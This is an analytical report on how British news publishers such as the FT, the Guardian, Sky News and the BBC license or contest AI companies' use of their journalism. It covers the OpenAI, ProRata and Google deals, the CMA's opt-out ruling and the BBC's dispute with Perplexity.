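Kelly thinks publishers judge traffic from ChatGPT by the wrong standard. He argued that a start-up that got nothing from Google would be "thrilled" with it. That may be a reasonable standard for a start-up, but the Guardian, which had 865 editorial staff in March 2026, has to pay them from a business that grew through search traffic. The Scott Trust's report lists the effect of AI on search referrals among its commercial risks and describes licensing deals as a way to control the risks of AI.

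Attribution can also do harm, because ChatGPT sometimes makes things up, and a false claim attributed to the FT could damage a newspaper that bankers pay for accurate information. John Ridding, the FT's chief executive at the time, said the deal would need "appropriate safeguards" for the FT's content and brand, but neither company said what those safeguards were.

Ridding also expected the deal to provide "early insights into how content is surfaced through AI". This information could be very valuable, since it would show which articles ChatGPT's users want and help the FT set a price for its next deal. The announcement contains no promise of specific records, such as how often ChatGPT retrieved an FT article or how many users clicked through. If OpenAI had given the FT all the usage data it wanted, the FT would have had less reason to help SPUR write a standard for such data, although it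 may have wanted the standard mainly for companies that don't pay.

### The argument over signing

Ridding justified the deal by arguing that AI companies should pay for journalism and that refusing would not stop them. "What's never possible is turning back time," he said, and he preferred the FT to be "inside the development loop". A month earlier he had told Nieman Lab that AI developers who took readers away from publishers would undermine the news their own models are trained on, so both sides had an interest in a deal.

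That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because although AI developers all need somebody to keep reporting the news, each can leave the others to pay for it. If OpenAI's fees help to keep the FT's newsroom going, a rival that scrapes the FT's articles benefits just as much without paying. OpenAI's fear of lawsuits and its need for reliable access to new articles were probably bigger reasons for it to sign.

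By contrast, The Economist's president told a Press Gazette conference in September 2025 that the company had signed no AI deals because products like ChatGPT are competing publishers. On this view, a licence helps a rival win over the publisher's own readers.

The FT's subscription figures give some idea of how many subscribers could cancel because of ChatGPT's summaries before the FT lost money on a licence. The FT earned £110 million from individual subscribers in 2024, at around £400 each. A fee of $5 million a year would equal the payments of about 9,300 of them, or roughly one in 30. At $1 million a year, the break-even point would be about one in 150. For the Guardian, $5 million equals about 3% of its revenue from digital readers.

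The calculation should count only readers lost because of the licence, and on that basis the FT and the Economist could both be right. Refusing a licence would keep few of the readers who only want the facts, since ChatGPT can get those from other outlets. Analysis is harder to replace, because a subscriber who pays for the Economist's view of a bank merger can't get it from a news agency, so the Economist has more to lose by letting OpenAI summarise it. The FT sells both kinds of journalism, and its licence covers the premium articles too.

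CJR counted nearly twenty media groups with OpenAI licences by December 2025. It cited Kari McMahon's argument in A Media Operator that publishers' "knee-jerk" deals could make it harder to agree industry-wide licensing standards. Secrecy about the terms adds to the problem, because a publisher negotiating in 2026 can't find out what the FT got in 2024. The FT and the Guardian still helped to found SPUR after signing with OpenAI.

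By early December 2026, the FT, the Guardian and OpenAI had not said how long their licences last or announced a renewal. Axel Springer's contract reportedly runs for three years and News Corp's for five. If the FT and the Guardian signed for three years, the FT's licence would end in April 2027 and the Guardian's in February 2028. Ridding has since handed over to Jon Slade, and Underwood announced in September 2025 that he was leaving for the book publisher Bloomsbury, so neither is likely to negotiate the next contract.

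OpenAI will have less to gain from the FT's archive in their next deal, because it may already have trained on it, so the FT will mostly be selling new reporting. Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said in April 2024 that the most important part of his company's OpenAI deal was the payment for new stories.

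## ProRata: revenue sharing with the FT, Guardian and Sky News

ProRata, a Californian start-up, sells advertising beside AI answers written from licensed articles and gives half the revenue to the publishers whose articles contributed. It pays no licence fee. Unlike with a fixed fee, the FT earns money from ProRata only if people ask questions, the answers draw on FT articles, and advertisers pay to appear next to them.

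Bill Gross founded ProRata in 2024. In the 1990s his company GoTo.com had changed how search engines make money by selling places in search results to advertisers, who paid only when somebody clicked. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *A Cash Infusion from Chatbots?* (2025), Gross had the idea for ProRata when the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and he wondered how small creators, who can't afford such a lawsuit, would get paid.

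The FT signed on 7 August 2024, together with Fortune, Axel Springer and The Atlantic, before ProRata had launched a product. All four already had agreements with other AI companies (Tobitt, 2024, *FT, Atlantic, Axel Springer and Fortune get behind AI start-up’s per-use compensation*). The Guardian and Sky News announced their agreements on 20 November, according to Maher (2024, *DMG Media invests in news publisher-compensating generative AI start-up Prorata*), a day earlier than the date in Tobitt's list. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, also signed and bought a stake in ProRata.

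ProRata offers every publisher the same terms. Its chief business officer, Annelies Jansen, told Tobitt (2025), in *Prorata*, that she dislikes the word "deal" because "a deal's a negotiation". She also said the agreements let ProRata use articles in answers but not for training. However, the Columbia Journalism Review said the FT and other partners let ProRata train its model on their archives. Jansen's account of the contracts is probably more reliable, because she helped to sell them.

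### What an answer pays

In a hypothetical example, a reader asks whether two banks are merging, and the advertisement beside the answer earns 10p. ProRata keeps 5p. If its software attributes 60% of the answer to the FT, 30% to the Guardian and 10% to Sky News, they receive 3p, 1.5p and 0.5p respectively.

The table shows how many such answers each publisher would need to earn £1 million, which is near the bottom of OpenAI's reported early offers. The last column assumes that an answer earns 1p instead of 10p.

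| Share of each answer | Payment at 10p an answer | Answers needed for £1m at 10p | Answers needed for £1m at 1p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3p | 33 million | 333 million |
| 30% | 1.5p | 67 million | 667 million |
| 10% | 0.5p | 200 million | 2 billion |

An average of 10p per answer is optimistic. Gross gave the example of a shipping company that pays $5, or about £3.70, per click on its advertisement. At that price, one reader in 37 would have to click for the average answer to earn 10p, and most advertisers pay much less than $5.

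In Gelfand's interview with him, *How Bill Gross is Ensuring Creators Get Their Fair Share*, Gross also described a monthly statement that a publisher might get. In his example, ProRata handled 42,150,000 queries, and the publisher's articles appeared in 7,422 of the answers, making up 23% of each on average. Gross didn't say how much the publisher would receive, but at 10p an answer it would be £85.

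Publishers can earn even less per use when they charge AI companies for each page crawled. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) contrasted such rates with the fees in direct deals, which go mostly to the largest groups. At $0.001 a page, a publisher would need about 1.35 billion fetches to earn £1 million.

Gross told Gelfand that ProRata pools each month's revenue and divides it by contribution. This would matter to the FT, because advertisers usually pay more to reach somebody asking about mergers than somebody asking about celebrities, and a common pool would share that extra revenue with every other publisher. Jansen, however, has said that ProRata splits revenue answer by answer. ProRata may have changed its method, or Gross or Jansen may have been simplifying.

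### How ProRata measures a contribution

ProRata has outlined its method. A language model breaks a finished answer into separate claims. Software then looks for each claim in the licensed articles and calculates how much of the answer came from each source. Gross told the Columbia Journalism Review that the calculation takes into account who reported the information first, and that the whole process takes a tenth of a second. Readers see the resulting percentages in a bar displayed with the answer.

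ProRata has not explained how much weight its scoring gives each claim, how closely an article has to match, or how much a publisher gains by being first. When it announced the Guardian and Sky News agreements, it called its scoring method "a proprietary algorithmic approach" and said it had several patents pending.

These choices could decide who gets paid. Suppose the FT breaks the merger story, the Guardian and Sky News confirm it two hours later, and the answer consists of one claim that appears in all three articles. The FT gets the whole 5p if only the first report counts, but each publisher gets about 1.7p if every matching article counts equally. The FT could reasonably argue that nobody would have had the story without its reporters, and Sky News could reply that it paid its own reporters to confirm it.

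*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) proposes another method, in which software breaks articles into blocks of information in advance and records every publisher that reported each block. The model then cites the blocks it uses, so the FT could earn credit for the merger story even if the search engine fetched only the Guardian's version. Somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money between the two publishers.

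Matching a claim to an article also doesn't prove that the model got it there. This matters less in ProRata's own product, where the company knows which articles it put into the model's input, than in the service ProRata (2025) wants to sell to other AI companies, which would check their answers against its partners' articles. Gross said ProRata tracks only publishers that have given permission. If a newspaper outside the scheme broke the merger story, a partner that merely repeated it could get the credit.

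A publisher would struggle to check its score because it would need the full answers, the competing articles, the scoring rules and ProRata's advertising revenue. In its summary for prospective partners, ProRata promises "data and insights" through an online portal. It doesn't mention a right to audit there, though the contracts may contain one.

ProRata has no obvious reason to favour one publisher over another, since it keeps half the revenue however the rest is divided. But DMG Media is a shareholder, the chief executive of The Atlantic sits on the board, and both companies are paid from the same half as the FT, the Guardian and Sky News. Nobody has produced evidence of favouritism, but an independent audit would be more useful to the FT than a portal that ProRata runs itself.

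### From a chatbot to search boxes

ProRata first built its own chatbot, Gist.ai, which answers questions using only licensed content. It launched a test version in December 2024. The company had planned to charge for subscriptions and share half the revenue. By July 2025 it had switched to advertising, and Jansen was describing Gist.ai as a proof of concept.

ProRata's main product is now a search box that publishers put on their websites. The trade magazine Adweek installed an early version in June 2025 for an advertising festival in France, and the box's answers also drew on travel and lifestyle articles from other publishers. A question typed on one publisher's site can therefore earn money for another. For example, the Guardian could be paid for an answer on the website of Metro, a DMG Media newspaper that uses the box. Publishers can also earn money by hosting the advertisements, though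 it is unclear whether that money comes out of ProRata's half.

Jansen argues that publishers now compete with big technology companies rather than with each other. That argument is more convincing for the Guardian than for the FT. An FT subscriber brings in around £400 a year, so at 3p an answer the FT would need more than 13,000 answers a year to replace the revenue from one reader who cancelled because other newspapers' search boxes were good enough.

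The number of publications ProRata licenses has grown quickly, from about 500 in mid-2025 to more than 700 that September. By 2026 it had over 200 partners with almost 1,500 publications, and more than 150 of those had installed the search box, Jansen told the Reuters Institute. More sources make for better answers, but revenue has to grow as fast as the number of publications for the average payment to stay the same.

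ProRata has published no figure for what it has paid publishers. In June 2026 it announced that five more companies, including BuzzFeed and Sports Illustrated, were adopting its search box and a new advertising format. The FT, the Guardian and Sky News were not among them. ProRata also said in *5 Major Publishers Adopting Gist's New Ad Format* (2026) that it was on track for 500 million questions by the end of that month and more than 1 billion a month by the end of September. The five companies' sites together have at most 1 billion page views a month, so the target seems very high unless it includes questions that the box merely suggests to readers.

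Even if ProRata reached a billion paid answers a month at 1p each, the publishers' half would be £60 million a year. Divided equally among 1,500 publications, that is £40,000 each. The Guardian would surely get more than an equal share, but it would need one-sixtieth of all the credit to earn £1 million a year.

The start-up has raised over $75 million, so it can afford to wait for advertisers. It now brands its products as Gist and has started selling a platform that it says helps "brands and businesses" become more visible in AI answers. This could attract the advertisers whose money the publishers need, but it could also make publishers the less important customers.

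### The missing AI companies

Most people ask questions on Google or ChatGPT, where ProRata's revenue split doesn't apply. When the FT signed, ProRata said it would offer its technology to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither has announced using it. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, told the Columbia Journalism Review that his favourite solution would be something like ProRata's technology underneath every AI model. He had signed with OpenAI anyway, because it was better than nothing.

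Gross hopes publishers will jointly block AI companies' crawlers until those companies run short of material and come to ProRata voluntarily. But the FT and the Guardian have licensed their articles to OpenAI, so OpenAI doesn't need ProRata to get them. Other developers can ignore robots.txt or buy scraped copies.

Sharing revenue may still look more attractive to publishers that never got a large licence. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, wrote that big licensing deals seemed to be slowing down, though his website uses ProRata's search box. He also argued that AI companies should pay for the library behind their answers, as well as for the articles that appear in them. This is a good objection to paying only by use, because the FT has to employ banking reporters even in months when nobody asks about a merger, and a fixed fee helps to cover those months.

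In November 2026 Yahoo, which has a large audience of its own, became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, a rival to ProRata that pays publishers for content used in AI search, according to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*.

### Sky News's only known licence

For the FT and the Guardian, the ProRata deals are small additions to contracts with much bigger AI companies. Sky News had no other publicly known AI content deal before SPUR.

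Sky News has good reason to look for new income. Its executive chairman, David Rhodes, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Sky had been investing more than £100 million a year in news, which it funds mostly through advertising. A peer noted in the same hearing, published as *The future of news* (2024), that the guarantees Sky News received when Comcast bought its parent company run only until 2028. Rhodes expected Comcast to stay committed, and called news "essentially an intellectual property business".

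Tobitt (2025) reported in *Sky News chief on ‘halo-effect’ of personality-driven news* that by June 2025 Rhodes was "very focused on attribution models". He strongly backed grounding, which he called imperfect but critically important. His preference makes sense for a publisher that wants to be paid by use, because software can record which articles a grounded answer drew on, whereas nobody can reliably trace an ordinary sentence from a trained model back to one Sky News report.

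That same month, Sky News reported a problem that revenue sharing would not fix. In *Can we trust ChatGPT despite it 'hallucinating' answers?*, its deputy political editor, Coates (2025), described how ChatGPT had made up entire transcripts of his podcast. Sky News has announced no legal action over this.

Raj (2025), Sky's chief operating officer in Britain, made a broader complaint in *Innovation with Integrity*, an essay the company updated in August 2026. He wrote that AI systems summarise journalism with little attribution and no guarantee of accuracy, and sometimes cite reputable outlets for things those outlets never published. He didn't say which AI companies were responsible. He wanted the law to require permission and payment, and to give rights holders stronger enforcement, including audit rights. The essay discusses SPUR and a government-backed licensing marketplace called the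 Creative Content Exchange but doesn't mention ProRata, which suggests that Sky's managers no longer see the start-up as central to their plans.

Rhodes's priority is video. "We are working with Prorata on a proper attribution model," he said at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, but he thought a video answer would be better. Ponsford also reported in *Keyword search dying, video search is future says Sky News boss* that Sky News had chosen another company, Arc XP, to improve search on its own sites. ProRata's product handled only text in July 2025, though Jansen said the company was working on video and audio.

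Sky News had announced no second AI content licence by early December 2026, though it could have signed one privately.

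## The FT and Guardian agreements with Google

In the three months before SPUR's launch, first the Guardian and then the FT agreed to take money from Google. Google was already using their articles in AI Overviews for free, and neither newspaper could stop this without losing much of its search traffic. By contrast, a publisher that dislikes OpenAI's terms can block GPTBot and lose little.

### Why publishers couldn't refuse

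Google's search crawler also supplies AI Overviews, so a newspaper that blocked it would eventually disappear from Google's search results. The News Media Association, the trade body for British newspapers, argued in *Publisher Controls CR* that Google was using newspapers' dependence on its search engine to get material for its AI products.

Publishers' one other option, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*, was to mark each article "nosnippet", which tells search engines not to show any of its text. This kept the article out of AI Overviews but also left little more than a headline in ordinary search results. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned in 2019 that such results would get 45% fewer clicks.

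Publishers have blamed AI Overviews for a somewhat smaller loss. Independent publishers complained to the British and European competition authorities in June 2025, alleging that traffic fell by 34.5% or more after the summaries appeared, according to PPC Land's *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge*. Both percentages come from interested parties and don't measure quite the same thing. But if they are even roughly right, a newspaper would have lost more by using nosnippet than by accepting the summaries.

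The other British evidence is mostly indirect. The Telegraph did not publish the traffic figures behind its complaint about AI Overviews. Ponsford reported that Google's platforms had 36 billion page views in Britain in April 2026, 31% more than a year earlier and more than the next 24 biggest website publishers combined. This fits the complaint that people now read answers on Google instead of clicking through, but growth in Google's other services could also explain it.

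By June 2026 Google was telling publishers how often their pages appeared in its AI search features but not how often anyone clicked on them, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. The head of search at a large lifestyle publisher suspected that Google was withholding the click data because there were so few clicks.

### From News Showcase to the AI pilot

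Google had already paid British newspapers through News Showcase, a feature of Google News. When it launched the feature in 2020, it promised publishers around the world $1 billion over three years to appear in it. Ponsford reported that national newspapers in Britain each got more than £1 million a year for a place in "an obscure corner of Google News". The FT, the Guardian and the Telegraph all took part, according to *Table showing the 35 public sourced URLs*, a list compiled by the FT's consultancy business, FT Strategies.

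Many publishers thought Google had invented Showcase to buy goodwill and put off regulation. Google paid most generously in Australia, where legislators were pushing hardest to make it pay for news.

On 10 December 2025, Google announced an AI pilot programme with the Guardian, the Washington Post, Der Spiegel, El País and several others in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025). Press Gazette reported that the new deals built on existing partnerships, which were mostly Showcase contracts. The day before the announcement, the European Commission had opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Google must have begun negotiating with publishers well before the investigation opened, but it had known for months that regulators were interested.

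Google executives Stein and Zaidi wrote that the company pays partners for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". Extended display rights let Google show more of an article than the headline and short extract in a search result. An API, or application programming interface, lets Google's software request articles directly from the publisher's system. This could be faster than crawling and give Google cleaner copies, as well as articles that a paywall would otherwise hide.

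Google said it was testing AI-written overviews of articles on the participating newspapers' Google News pages, as well as audio briefings. It promised clear attribution and links in both. The pilot's listed experiments did not include AI Overviews, the product that publishers were complaining about.

The FT's chief executive, Jon Slade, announced its agreement with Google at a London conference on 11 February 2026, fifteen days before SPUR's launch. PPC Land described it as a content licensing deal for a "series of AI pilot projects". In June 2025, Slade had complained about how much publishers were spending to keep AI companies out. Roush (2026) reported in *FT signs AI deal with Google* that he now commended Google for "showing up to the debate".

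### What Google pays and what it gets

Neither newspaper has published its contract. Most public information about the deals comes from Ponsford, who reported in August 2026 that Google's AI deals run for two years and bring the Guardian and the FT single-figure millions a year each. If he meant pounds, each annual fee is between £1 million and £9 million. That would be 0.2 to 1.6% of the FT's revenue and 0.4 to 3.2% of the Guardian's, and similar to OpenAI's early offers to publishers.

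A publisher could gain less than the AI fee if it loses Showcase money. For example, if the Guardian got £3 million a year from the AI deal but lost £1 million from Showcase, it would be only £2 million better off, and Google would have gained rights that Showcase never gave it. Jason Kint, who runs an American trade body for online publishers, told Ponsford that publishers have Showcase money built into their annual budgets and might have to lay off journalists without it. Google replied that it was still renewing Showcase agreements, but it did not answer Ponsford's question about whether the AI deals were replacing them.

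Ponsford also reported that Google offers the deals on take-it-or-leave-it terms, with non-disclosure agreements and no-sue clauses, under which publishers give up the right to bring certain claims. A source with close knowledge of Google said the company was "renting peace" and would stop paying once it no longer needed to.

Nobody has reported whether the clause covers Google's past use of articles, its use during the contract, or both, so it is unclear how much a publisher gives up. Few newspapers would sue Google anyway because of the legal costs, which Kint put at hundreds of millions. The clause would matter more if another publisher won a case. The American media group Penske is already suing Google, and if it wins, others could bring similar claims that the FT and the Guardian might have signed away.

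One major publisher told Ponsford that it could leave its deal with 90 days' notice. If the FT and the Guardian can do the same, they are much less tied to Google than a two-year contract suggests. It is unclear whether a promise not to sue would end when the contract does.

The Guardian has lobbied against Google despite the no-sue clauses. It had already joined the pilot when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, began consulting on new rules for Google in January 2026. The Guardian asked the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. The FT asked for quicker action and an independent audit of Google's compliance.

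### Access or training

Google says publicly that it pays for access to journalism and not for training. Roxanne Carter, its head of public policy for copyright, told British parliamentarians that Google does not need a licence to train on web pages without a paywall, because training is a statistical analysis of text. Digiday reported that she was willing for Google to pay for archives, data that isn't on the open web, delivery through APIs, and work whose owners have opted out of training.

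Ponsford, by contrast, reported that the confidential deals Google was offering most major British publishers include permission for training, as well as for grounding and AI Mode, the version of Google search in which AI writes the whole response. He did not say he had seen the FT's or the Guardian's contract, and both papers signed months before his article. But if Google offers everyone the same terms, their contracts probably cover training too.

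Both accounts could be true. A contract can set a price for display rights and an API, and also include permission to train at no extra charge. Google would then get the permission without conceding that it owed anything for training. Kint thinks this is the purpose of the deals. He said Google was "trying to bundle rights into larger deals" because paying everybody for their content would eat into its profits.

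Carter's distinction also affects the two newspapers differently. Google says the FT's paywalled articles are worth paying for, but claims the right to train on free pages like the Guardian's without paying. Permission to train is therefore worth more to Google from the FT than from the Guardian, unless a court or Parliament rejects Google's view of copyright.

Google applies a similar distinction to AI answers. According to Digiday, it accepts that an answer that names or links to its source may be subject to copyright, but thinks an answer without attribution is not. This would be a bad rule for publishers, since Google could reduce what it owes the Guardian by leaving out the Guardian's name.

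### The right to opt out

On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their articles out of its AI products while staying in search. It could do this because in October 2025 it had designated Google as having "strategic market status", which allows the CMA to set conduct rules for a company with substantial and entrenched market power.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers control over both training and grounding. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how this should work:

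| Control | What a publisher can stop |
|---|---|
| Google-Extended, with a wider scope than before | Training of Google's AI models, inside and outside search, and grounding of answers in products such as Gemini |
| A new search control | Grounding of answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode |

The FT could therefore refuse training and still appear in AI Overviews, but not as a source in Gemini, because one control covers both training and use as a Gemini source. Google had argued against separating the two. It told the CMA that publishers would be "free-riding" if they stayed in AI answers for the traffic while withholding the articles that make AI products possible.

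Google must not punish a publisher in ordinary search for opting out, for example by ranking it lower or showing its pages without extracts. This removes the main disadvantage of nosnippet. Google also has to report how often people see and click on a publisher's content in its AI search features. It can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, although the BBC, the FT and the Guardian had asked for separate ones.

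According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply and has three more months to let publishers opt out page by page. The Guardian could then withhold an exclusive investigation from AI Overviews but leave its recipes in. Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out* reported that Google planned to start testing a control with some British media sites on the day of the ruling. In February, less than four months earlier, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news partnerships in Europe, had called such an opt-out a "huge engineering project" at the conference where Slade announced the FT's deal (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers as FT joins AI*).

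The rule does not require Google to remove articles from models already trained on them, and Google can still get articles from open-source datasets that collected them legally. The rule covers only AI answers shown to people in Britain, while the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue abroad, though Google has said it will offer its search control worldwide. The CMA also did not require Google to pay anyone, but it said in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which sets out its reasons, that it might introduce further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

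Some publishers told the CMA that if AI features take up more and more of the results page, opting out of them will amount to leaving search, according to the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*.

A signed deal can also take away a publisher's right to opt out. The CMA's notes allow Google to negotiate an agreement about how a publisher uses the controls, so Google can pay a newspaper to stay opted in. Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out of Google*). The CMA's ban on punishing publishers probably doesn't prevent this, because it covers how Google treats them in ordinary search results, not who gets a contract.

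Ponsford warned that these deals could make the ruling "largely irrelevant" if most British publishers sign. But publishers can also sell their right to refuse, and the CMA intended that right to strengthen them in negotiations. The regulator plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers because an increase in deals could mean that Google has a stronger reason to pay.

If contracts signed after June 2026 pay more than the Guardian's and the FT's earlier ones, the opt-out has probably helped. The number of deals alone won't show who is right. Non-disclosure agreements keep publishers from comparing prices, but the CMA can demand them from Google.

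The FT and the Guardian have not said whether their contracts limit their use of the controls. If they can leave with 90 days' notice, they could now ask Google for more money and credibly threaten to opt out. Neither has announced doing so.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A well-placed industry source told Ponsford that publishers facing Google's offers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, the police separately offer two suspects a deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years instead of one.

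The source argued that a publisher has "no upside to saying no", because a competitor that signs gets the cash and the little traffic Google still sends. The table below illustrates this with invented figures. Google offers two similar newspapers £3 million a year each. If only one signs, it also wins readers worth £2 million from the other, whose articles no longer appear in Google's AI answers. If both refuse, Google raises its offer to £4 million each.

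| | The Herald refuses | The Herald signs |
|---|---|---|
| The Courier refuses | Courier £4m, Herald £4m | Courier loses £2m, Herald gains £5m |
| The Courier signs | Courier gains £5m, Herald loses £2m | Courier £3m, Herald £3m |

If the Herald refuses, the Courier earns £5 million by signing and £4 million by refusing. If the Herald signs, the Courier earns £3 million by signing and loses £2 million by refusing. Signing is therefore better for the Courier either way, and the same is true for the Herald. Both sign and earn £3 million each, £1 million less than if both had refused.

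The example is a prisoner's dilemma only because the £4 million Google would pay each newspaper after a joint refusal is between £3 million and £5 million. If Google would pay each less than £3 million, both would be right to sign. If it would pay each more than £5 million, neither would gain by signing alone, and each would only need to trust the other to refuse.

When the Guardian and the FT signed with Google, neither could keep its articles out of AI Overviews without damaging its place in search, so turning down the pilot would not have withheld much from Google. They were choosing between having Google use their work for free and having it use somewhat more for a fee. They gave up some rights in return, including the right to bring certain claims, but it is hard to see how refusing together would have made Google pay more.

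The opt-out lets publishers jointly withhold their work from Google, but Google probably would not pay much to get it back. If the FT, the Guardian and the Telegraph all withheld their reports of a bank merger, Google could still use reports from a news agency, a foreign newspaper or the BBC. To work, a boycott of ordinary news would therefore have to include nearly every news organisation, and competition law limits how far rivals can agree to boycott a customer.

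Google could afford to pay more. Press Gazette estimates that Google took £21.5 billion of British advertising spending in 2025. Paying 30 British publishers an extra £3 million a year each would cost £90 million, or about 0.4% of that. Google would probably worry more about the precedent, since publishers in other countries would ask for the same.

Showcase is some evidence that pressure works, because Google paid the most where it faced the toughest legislators. But the pressure in Australia came from a threatened law, and Google may respond differently to publishers who withhold their articles.

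Even if Google never raised its offer, publishers could gain from a joint refusal because they might get their readers back. When one newspaper opts out, Google can write the same summary from other newspapers' articles, and readers still have no reason to click. If most newspapers opted out, though, Google might have to write a worse summary or show only links. Cohen and Davies (2026) argue in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* that the main harm of AI Overviews is that Google keeps traffic that would otherwise go to publishers, and that an individual opt-out is not a meaningful choice. By the same reasoning, a large group might recover traffic that a single newspaper can't, though nobody has tried it.

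This would be most useful for exclusive reporting and analysis. The FT sells a lot of both, and it depends less on search traffic than newspapers funded by advertising do. Digiday expected subscription publishers to be more willing to test the opt-out for the same reason. The FT and the Guardian, two of the newspapers best able to risk refusing Google, were among the first in Britain to sign. Their agreements make it harder for a newspaper that needs the advertising revenue to refuse.

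Unlike the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, publishers can talk to each other and will face the same choice again when their contracts end. When the dilemma is repeated, players can cooperate by refusing to help anyone who betrayed them last time. But they have to know who betrayed them, and Google's non-disclosure agreements make that difficult. Ponsford described publishers who call for unity at industry events and then sign in private.

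Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google manager, suggested to Ponsford a different form of cooperation, in which publishers would block AI crawlers and together sell access to their articles through a shared API with a subscription fee. They would then have their own records of what AI companies fetched. He added that a publisher could join the scheme and still sign individual deals. That would make it easier to recruit the FT and the Guardian, but Google would have little reason to subscribe for articles it already gets from them directly.

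Waiting is also risky. The source who described the dilemma thought Google might win the consumer AI market within two years and would then have no need to pay publishers. If so, the Guardian and the FT may never get better terms from Google than those in their first AI contracts.

Google told Ponsford in August 2026 that more than 200 publications had joined the pilot, and on 15 October Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026) gave the total as 400. Reuters' *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) listed the FT among the publishers that had joined, almost certainly under the agreement Slade had announced in February. Neither company announced a second agreement, and Google still called the programme a pilot in its headline.

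Google also described what it was buying more broadly than it had the previous December. According to MediaPost's *Google Finds Links To Expand News Pilot Beyond 400 Publications* (2026), it was now paying for the "delivery and use" of journalism to develop new AI features. That could include training, but it could equally mean using articles to build and test products such as the audio briefings.

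## The BBC's complaint against Perplexity and its tests of AI answers

In June 2025 the BBC threatened to sue the San Francisco AI search company Perplexity in a letter to its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. The FT broke the story on 20 June. The BBC reported that it had never before taken such action against an AI company. Unlike the FT and the Guardian, it had no known contract with any AI company.

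### The BBC's letter

The BBC complained that Perplexity was reproducing parts of its articles word for word. Perplexity's answers also linked to recently published BBC articles, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Rejects BBC's Legal Claims Over AI-Driven News Content Reuse*. The BBC had disallowed two of Perplexity's crawlers in its robots.txt file, but it wrote that the company "is clearly not respecting robots.txt". It also claimed to have evidence that Perplexity had trained its "default AI model" on BBC content. The Decoder's *BBC threatens Perplexity with legal action over alleged unauthorized use* identified this model as Sonar.

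The links to new articles are evidence of grounding rather than training. They don't prove that Perplexity crawled the BBC's site against the BBC's instructions, since Perplexity could have found the text on another website. CNN alleges in a lawsuit that Perplexity copies CNN's work from third-party platforms as well as from CNN, according to Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026). Training is much harder to prove from outside the company, and the BBC has not published its evidence.

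The BBC argued that Perplexity had infringed its copyright in the UK and breached its terms of use. The Guardian's *BBC threatens legal action against AI startup over content scraping* (2025) reported that the BBC also said Perplexity "directly competes with the BBC's own services" because people who read the answers don't need to visit the BBC. The BBC had been registering copyright in its news website in the United States since October 2024. Registration can entitle it to statutory damages, which an American court can award without proof of the owner's financial loss. That would help the BBC because it loses little money when readers stay away.

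The BBC demanded that Perplexity immediately stop using its content, delete any it held and propose compensation for what it had already used. Otherwise, the BBC might seek a court order to stop the use, according to *BBC threatens legal action against AI startup Perplexity over content scraping* (Nair and Mehar, 2025). The press reports mention no sum and no offer to license future use.

### Perplexity's reply

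Perplexity called the BBC's claims "manipulative and opportunistic" and accused the broadcaster of "a fundamental misunderstanding of technology, the internet and intellectual property law". It also said the BBC would "do anything to preserve Google's illegal monopoly", but did not explain what Google had to do with the complaint.

heise online's *Content scraping* guessed that Perplexity meant Google's payments to media companies for using their work in its news products. Perplexity may also have been thinking of the American judge who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, a market where Perplexity competes with it. Nobody has produced evidence that the BBC acted on Google's behalf, and the BBC later asked the CMA to make Google disclose more about its AI search features.

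Perplexity could fairly complain of unequal treatment. Google was also using BBC articles in AI Overviews, but the BBC is not publicly known to have sent Google a similar letter. The BBC couldn't block Google's search crawler without disappearing from Google's results, whereas it would lose very little from a dispute with Perplexity.

Perplexity said it does not build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI train on enormous amounts of text. It therefore denied using website content for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Its customers can choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or use Perplexity's own model, which it made by refining Meta's Llama.

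This denial doesn't fully answer the BBC. Refining Llama is also a form of training, so Perplexity could have trained on BBC articles without doing any pre-training. Or Meta may have trained Llama on BBC articles before Perplexity got it, in which case the BBC's complaint about training would mostly be with Meta. Neither possibility affects the complaint about answers, since Perplexity can find a BBC article and copy a paragraph from it regardless of who trained the model.

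In an interview with Fast Company a year earlier, Srinivas had denied that Perplexity's crawlers ignored robots.txt. Perplexity has also tried to win publishers over by sharing revenue with Time, Fortune and Der Spiegel. Its head of publishing partnerships, Jessica Chan, told Fortune (2025) that there was "no world in which Perplexity is successful but publishers are not". If the BBC had wanted only a share of the revenue, it could probably have got one without making threats.

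### No announced lawsuit or settlement

By early December 2026, neither the BBC nor Perplexity had announced a lawsuit or a settlement. IPPR's *Levelling the playing field*, written for the debate over the BBC's next royal charter, mentions only the threat and says Perplexity continues to cite BBC content. This may be because the two settled privately or because Perplexity ignored the letter.

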